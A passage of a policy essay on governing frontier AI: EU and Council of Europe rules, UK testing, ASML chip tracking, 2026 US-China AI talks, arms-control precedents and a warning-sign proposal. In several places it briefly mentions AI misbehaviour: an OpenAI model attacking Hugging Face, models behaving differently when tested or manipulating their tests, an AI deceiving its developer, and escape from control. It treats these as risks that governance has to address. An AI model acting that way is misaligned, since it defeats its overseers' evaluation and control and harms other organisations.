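Opponents called the Omnibus a retreat. More than 120 civil society groups had attacked the Commission's original package, which also covered privacy law, as a historic rollback of digital rights. The delay means that people whom an AI system wrongly rejects for a job or a loan must wait another 16 months for the Act's protections. It also rewards governments and standards bodies for missing their deadlines.

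That criticism barely applies to frontier AI, since the duties on those models did not change. The precedent is more worrying, because companies that dislike the frontier rules now know that lawmakers can move a binding deadline. Changing a European law requires the agreement of the Parliament and the member states, which makes it much harder than revoking an American executive order, but lawmakers still did it with less than a week to spare.

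### A binding treaty that governments could agree on

Europe has also produced the first international AI treaty designed to be legally binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The EU and 11 non-member countries, including the United States and Japan, helped negotiate it.

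The convention requires governments to make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide for risk assessments, give people a way to complain, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The rules apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government may either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures".

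Negotiators reached agreement partly by leaving out subjects that would divide the parties to a frontier treaty. The convention excludes national defense, and governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research on AI that is not yet in use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. A secret government project to build superintelligence could fall under all three exceptions. Members will report to one another on what they have done, but the convention does not provide for inspecting data centers or counting chips.

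The United States, Britain, the EU, Israel and several smaller European countries signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. China did not take part in the negotiations. A signature only signals an intention to join, and the convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. By mid-2025 it had more than a dozen signatories and no ratifications.

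The convention gives limited encouragement to people who want a comprehensive treaty. It shows that dozens of governments can agree on a text about AI in roughly two years. But the text did not require any country to give up a military advantage or admit a rival's inspectors, and ratification was still slow.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has relied more on expertise than on law. The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but ministers repeatedly put off the bill during 2025. Many in government feared that strict rules would drive investment away.

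Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before and after release under voluntary agreements. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, about three times as many people as the EU's evaluation unit had a year later. The EU has few people to examine models but, unlike Britain, can compel companies to hand them over. Sharing staff or test results would help both, although a company might share less with the institute if it expected the findings to reach a regulator that could fine it.

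In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The same week, Britain did not join 21 countries and the European Commission in calling for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. A government that hopes to mediate between Washington and Beijing may want to stay neutral. But Kokotajlo argues that the United States should regulate its own companies before asking China to do the same, and this argument also applies to Britain, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

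### ASML and the supply of chips

Europe's strongest influence over a compute agreement would come from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the world's only commercial EUV lithography machines. The machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest features on a chip, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel all need them. ASML sold 44 in 2024. Each is about the size of a bus and depends on ASML for parts and maintenance, so inspectors could track them far more easily than millions of chips.

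One EUV machine could process enough silicon wafers for roughly 2.5 million AI chips a year, about eight times the 300,000 in the earlier example of a covert project. This assumes that the machine exposes 200 wafers an hour, runs 70 percent of the time, and has to expose each wafer 15 times, which gives about 82,000 finished wafers a year, each with 30 working chips. A government would also need the rest of a chip factory, a supply of memory chips and skilled staff. Even so, a treaty that accounted for every EUV machine would close off the easiest way to make advanced chips in secret.

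The Netherlands could offer ASML's sales and maintenance records as the first entries in an international registry. It could also allow sales of new machines only to buyers that agree to inspections. The second option would be much more powerful, but it would be risky to use against TSMC or Intel. The United States makes important parts of ASML's machines and could retaliate by withholding them. The Dutch government, rather than the EU, decides on export licenses. ASML would resist losing its largest customers.

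Europe has less influence over China than the ban on EUV sales suggests. China accounted for about 36 percent of ASML's revenue in 2024, mostly from older machines, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC uses these older machines to make AI chips for Huawei. Stopping their maintenance would hurt SMIC but also give China another reason to replace them.

China is already trying to build its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype, which had not yet made any working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Plan A's pause would not begin until the mid-2030s, by which time China might no longer need ASML.

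## Do small steps lead to a treaty or replace it?

The United States and China have begun to cooperate on AI without limiting it. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. People who want to start with transparency hope steps like these will make a treaty easier to reach, while supporters of a halt fear politicians will settle for such steps instead of a treaty.

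Small steps could both help bring about a treaty and weaken leaders' desire for one. A treaty needs leaders who want it and a way to check compliance. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that leaders will want a treaty in time, and a 30 percent chance that the means of checking it will be ready if they do. The chance of a working treaty is then 6 percent. If small steps doubled the chance of readiness to 60 percent but reassured leaders enough to cut the chance that they want a treaty to 15 percent, the chance of a working treaty would rise to 9 percent. If the chance that leaders want one fell below 10 percent, small steps would have made a treaty less likely. Past agreements give some idea of how large each effect can be.

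### The September summit

The two governments published different versions of what they had agreed. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits and promised another meeting "by November 2026", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about the superhuman AI that most treaty proposals aim to delay. The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term. But Chinese officials used "artificial intelligence" in their announcement and said the next round would be in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

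Chinese and US officials had already held a first AI dialogue at trade talks in the United States earlier that month, according to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Attaching AI to the trade talks gives the subject regular meetings and senior officials, but a new tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks too.

The governments had also given different accounts of their May summit in Beijing, where they agreed on "strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the accounts and found that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. Liu calls this a "mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity may help leaders agree to talk, but inspectors could not count chips under an agreement that the two governments interpreted differently.

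Washington and Beijing also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). Kratsios's objection does not strictly rule out Plan A, which would have no world regulator, but he seems very unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors.

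The incident channel could be more useful than the dialogue, but neither government has published rules for it. The White House did not say what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, neither government had yet said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

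The channel's purpose will depend on how a reportable incident is defined. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Under that rule, they might not have reported the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, since the victim was another American company and nobody was hurt. A rule covering any serious loss of control would have required them to report it.

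Chinese commentators have gone into more detail. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, lists what the governments still have to settle: what counts as a major risk, which incidents they must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one of them fails to report. A person involved in the Chinese side of the talks told the account that there was too little time in September to discuss specifics. A penalty for not reporting would make the channel much more like a treaty.

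American experts expect less. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes an October discussion in which Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggested "selective sharing", which could begin with incidents that are already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted technical exchanges on shared problems, such as how to test a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Neither idea requires a government to restrain its own companies.

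The talks may be worth having even if they never lead to a treaty. Former American officials argue that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Beijing presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency.

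### What happened in November

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the incident channel before the summit. He said on November 10 that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue and that the two countries would share methods of testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met on November 19, but it is unclear whether the dialogue took place that month. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days later, still described it as scheduled for November. The article proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

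Bessent did announce one result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He variously described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" and "major military actions". The broader version would require a person to take part every time an automated defense shot down a missile, while the narrower one would let each government decide which actions were major.

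China's account does not confirm either version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but mentions no military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. It would also be very hard to verify, because an outsider cannot see whether an officer considered an AI's recommendation or approved it without thinking.

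The two countries kept competing while they talked. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

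### What earlier AI agreements required

Governments have been making statements about advanced AI since 2023, and none of them has limited a model.

| Step | Who agreed | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Nothing binding. They recognized severe risks and promised to keep cooperating |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 AI companies at first | Publish a safety framework, voluntarily |
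| Nuclear weapons statement, November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | Nothing enforceable. They affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain | Nothing binding |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, August 2025 | UN General Assembly | The panel reports every year and governments meet to discuss AI, but nobody has to follow the advice |
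| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Dozens of countries, including the US and China | Nothing binding |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | Meet again and set up the channel. No published duty to report anything |
| Military AI, November 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi, by the American account | Keep humans involved, with no published text or checks |

The Seoul commitments are the best evidence in the table that small steps can lead to larger ones. Within 16 months, California had turned the voluntary practice of publishing a safety framework into a legal duty, and the EU had put similar requirements into its code. Some companies had written frameworks before Seoul, so the summit was not the only cause, but lawmakers found it easier to require something that leading companies already did.

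Agreements between countries have not become stricter in the same way. The United States signed the summit declaration at Bletchley, refused to sign the one in Paris, and voted in February 2026 against appointing the UN panel's members. The panel may not study military AI. The one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention, excludes national defense. If Bessent's account is right, the US-China promise has at least broadened in two years, from nuclear weapons to military action in general.

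### When small steps led further

The usual precedent for the incident channel is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link. In August 1963 they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater.

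The missile crisis gave leaders a reason to want both the hotline and the test ban. The hotline did not cause the ban, which diplomats had been negotiating since 1958. The hotline's later history fits the stepping-stone argument better. In 1971 the two countries agreed to notify each other at once of any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. In 1987 they agreed to open permanently staffed centers for exchanging notices, and the same centers later handled the notices that the START treaties required. Officials took more than 20 years to build up rules and staff that a treaty could use.

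A channel also works only if governments are willing to use it. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for more than two days, until detectors in Sweden picked up the radiation. Governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents only five months later. If an AI attacked computers abroad, the victims might similarly expose it. But people abroad would not notice an AI deceiving its developer inside a data center, so a government could keep that secret even with a channel open.

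Dialogue between the United States and China is least dependable during disputes, when the two governments would need it most. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

Seismology is the best precedent for research on verification. In 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear explosions. The American government then spent heavily on earthquake science, and *The Politics of Seismology* (2003), by the historian Kai-Henrik Barth, describes how this spending transformed the field. The research did not produce a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. American negotiators wanted seven inspections a year to check suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union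 would allow no more than three.

The investment proved useful later. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty did not take effect while they argued about how to measure the explosions. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. They then agreed on stricter checks, and the US Senate approved the treaty unanimously in 1990.

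James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, made a related point to the Brookings audience. He doubted that arms control is the right framework for AI today because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. The history of seismic monitoring suggests that scientists can start collecting the data before diplomats are ready. Joint tests of network taps or inference-only equipment would be the closest equivalent to the 1988 experiment.

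### When small steps took the place of larger ones

The 1963 test ban is also the most important case against the argument. Radioactive fallout in milk and children's teeth had made nuclear testing an urgent public issue. The treaty moved American and Soviet tests underground, where most people could forget about them. In *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer describes how American protest against nuclear weapons then faded for more than a decade.

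The United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 nuclear tests after signing the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963. Kennedy had won over his military chiefs partly by promising a vigorous program of underground testing. In the treaty's preamble, governments promised to keep seeking an end to all tests, but they did not finish a comprehensive treaty until 1996. The US Senate rejected that treaty three years later, and it has never come into force.

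Boyer names other causes for the loss of interest, including the Vietnam War. More protest in 1963 probably would not have won a complete ban, since the governments could not agree on inspections and the Senate might have rejected one. So the partial treaty probably weakened demand for a complete ban but may not have prevented one. For AI, the comparable danger would be rules that stopped models from attacking other companies but left companies free to automate their research out of sight.

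An agreement can also fail by limiting whatever is easiest to count. In 1972 the superpowers froze their numbers of missile launchers, which satellites could see. They did not limit the number of warheads per missile, so both put several on one missile and their warhead totals rose sharply. An AI agreement that capped the size of a training run could similarly push developers toward better algorithms or more inference.

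In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue that governments usually comply with international agreements because they mostly promise what they would have done anyway. Even perfect compliance with an agreement to hold a meeting is little evidence that a government would obey a cap on training, where cheating would bring a large gain.

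### How long arms agreements have lasted

Plan A would need to last about 11 years if the two governments signed in 2029. START, the first treaty to cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, was in force for 15 years, from 1994 to 2009. Its successor, New START, also lasted 15 years, until February 2026, but its full system of checks worked for only nine. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

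Nothing with similar limits has replaced New START. Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia announced agreements on nuclear risks in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). This suggests governments can keep talking after a treaty ends, but talking does not limit the number of weapons.

The Iran nuclear deal began with the kind of small step that transparency advocates recommend. In November 2013, Iran and six world powers signed an interim agreement that froze parts of Iran's program in return for limited relief from sanctions. They used the time to negotiate a full agreement, which they reached 20 months later. International inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its limits, but good verification did not protect the deal from a change of president. President Trump withdrew the United States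 in May 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, far above the deal's ceiling of 3.67 percent.

The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted much longer, since 1975, but it has no inspectors. President Nixon had made it easier to negotiate by giving up America's biological weapons in 1969, much as Kokotajlo hopes American regulation of AI would encourage China. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its program, which President Yeltsin admitted in 1992. Governments spent six years negotiating a system of checks, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A weak agreement may survive because it is so easy to break, and its weaknesses can go unfixed for as long as it survives.

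These four cases from a different technology are not enough to calculate a probability. They do make the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 48 percent chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years seem reasonable, though it may be too low for a deal that rests only on a president's signature.

### Where AI is different

AI's civilian uses make it harder to inspect than most weapons. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control is hardest when inspectors cannot easily tell military from civilian uses and the technology is spread throughout the economy, because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating then reveal too much else. AI chips meet both conditions. New START inspectors were checking a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, whereas the world has AI computing power equivalent to about 20 million H100 chips.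 Most of that computing power is in large data centers, which makes it easier to inspect.

Private companies also own the technology. This need not prevent a treaty. Chemical companies accept international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, and governments held trial inspections at chemical plants before finishing the text. But those companies did not depend on nerve gas for their income. A treaty on frontier AI would limit the main product of some of the world's most valuable companies, which would give them much more reason to resist.

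Speed may be the most serious difference. The treaty limiting underground nuclear tests took 16 years to come into force. Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. If he is right, governments may have about two years. Of these precedents, only the hotline, the accident convention and the Iran deal took less time, and all three followed a crisis or years of sanctions.

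The balance of power can also change between summits. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones on benchmark scores by 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May and about 3 percent after a September release. Benchmarks probably exaggerate how much China has caught up, because the gap narrows automatically as the leaders approach a perfect score. But two governments that fixed their shares of computing power in May might have wanted to renegotiate by October. During the Cold War, by contrast, each side had so many warheads that a few hidden ones made little difference.

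### Agreed warning signs and brakes

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposes an agreement that falls between a dialogue and a comprehensive treaty. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that the two countries should not try to negotiate how fast AI may advance. They disagree about privacy, censorship and military use, but neither would gain from losing control of its own AI or from a biological attack. They could therefore agree in advance on warning signs of either danger, and on which kinds of AI development would slow or stop if those signs appeared.

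Wagman suggests several possible signs:

- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sudden progress toward dangerous biological or hacking abilities
- unusual jumps in the use of computing power
- development methods that leave people less able to see what an AI is doing

The limits would have to take effect before a model gained a dangerous ability, since a model that could already escape control might be impossible to stop. A government that doubted the danger could join and expect to give up little, because it would not expect the warning signs to appear. That could make Wagman's plan easier to accept than Plan A, which limits development from the beginning.

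The signs would be hard to measure. METR's reviews of Anthropic found that even insiders can disagree about the evidence on automated research, and most of the other signs are also visible only from inside a company. An incident channel with clear definitions, outside evaluators and a chip registry would make the signs easier to measure, so Wagman's plan shows how small steps could together lead to a binding agreement.

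Somebody would also have to declare that a sign had appeared. A government in the lead would be tempted to explain it away, and one that was behind to sound the alarm. The proposal therefore needs either a panel of experts from both countries or a test that the two governments agree on before either knows which of them it would hurt.

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be likely enough to be caught, and costly enough, that obeying makes sense. A government that cared only about its interests would obey when

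chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If cheating has an even chance of being detected, the penalty must be more than twice the gain to deter it. Trade sanctions might be enough if cheating brought a few months' lead in ordinary AI products, but not if leaders thought it would bring permanent superiority. Leaders would then keep to the limits only if they feared the AI itself.

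Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. The task force is not based on a treaty. Its members, which include the United States and China, review each other's laws and publish lists of countries with weak controls. Banks then become wary of those countries. AI regulators could review each other similarly. But the lists work mainly because smaller countries need access to foreign banks, and no list could put the same pressure on the United States or China, the two largest economies.

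### Signs that small steps are leading somewhere

The precedents suggest watching whether a small step gives officials new information, equipment or rules that a later treaty could use, as the steps that grew into something larger did. The steps that stalled mostly gave the public a reason to stop worrying.

| What to watch | Sign of progress | Sign of a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Both governments publish the same definition and a deadline for reporting | Leaders announce the channel again without defining an incident |
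| Use of the channel | A government reports an embarrassing failure that the other had not discovered | Reports cover only what the press has already revealed |
| Computing power | The two countries exchange chip counts and compare them with their own intelligence | Each collects figures only to enforce export controls |
| Verification | Engineers from both countries test equipment in each other's data centers | Research stays in one country or loses its funding |
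| Domestic law | Disclosure triggers a duty to slow or stop | Politicians cite disclosure as a reason to do nothing more |
| Durability | Talks continue through a dispute over Taiwan, tariffs or chips | Either government suspends them in protest |

By early December 2026, none of the signs of progress had clearly appeared between Washington and Beijing. The talks continued after the November chip restrictions, but those restrictions were a mild test. The September summit was less than three months earlier, so it is too soon to treat the absence of the other signs as failure.

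The strongest sign that small steps are leading to a treaty would be a government reporting a failure that no one else had discovered, because it would be volunteering damaging information to its rival. Joint tests of equipment would matter almost as much, since they would shorten the time needed to start a treaty. Another summit statement about human control would add little. Defining an incident requires no new technology, so if the two governments still have no shared definition by the end of 2027, it will probably be because at least one of them does not want one.
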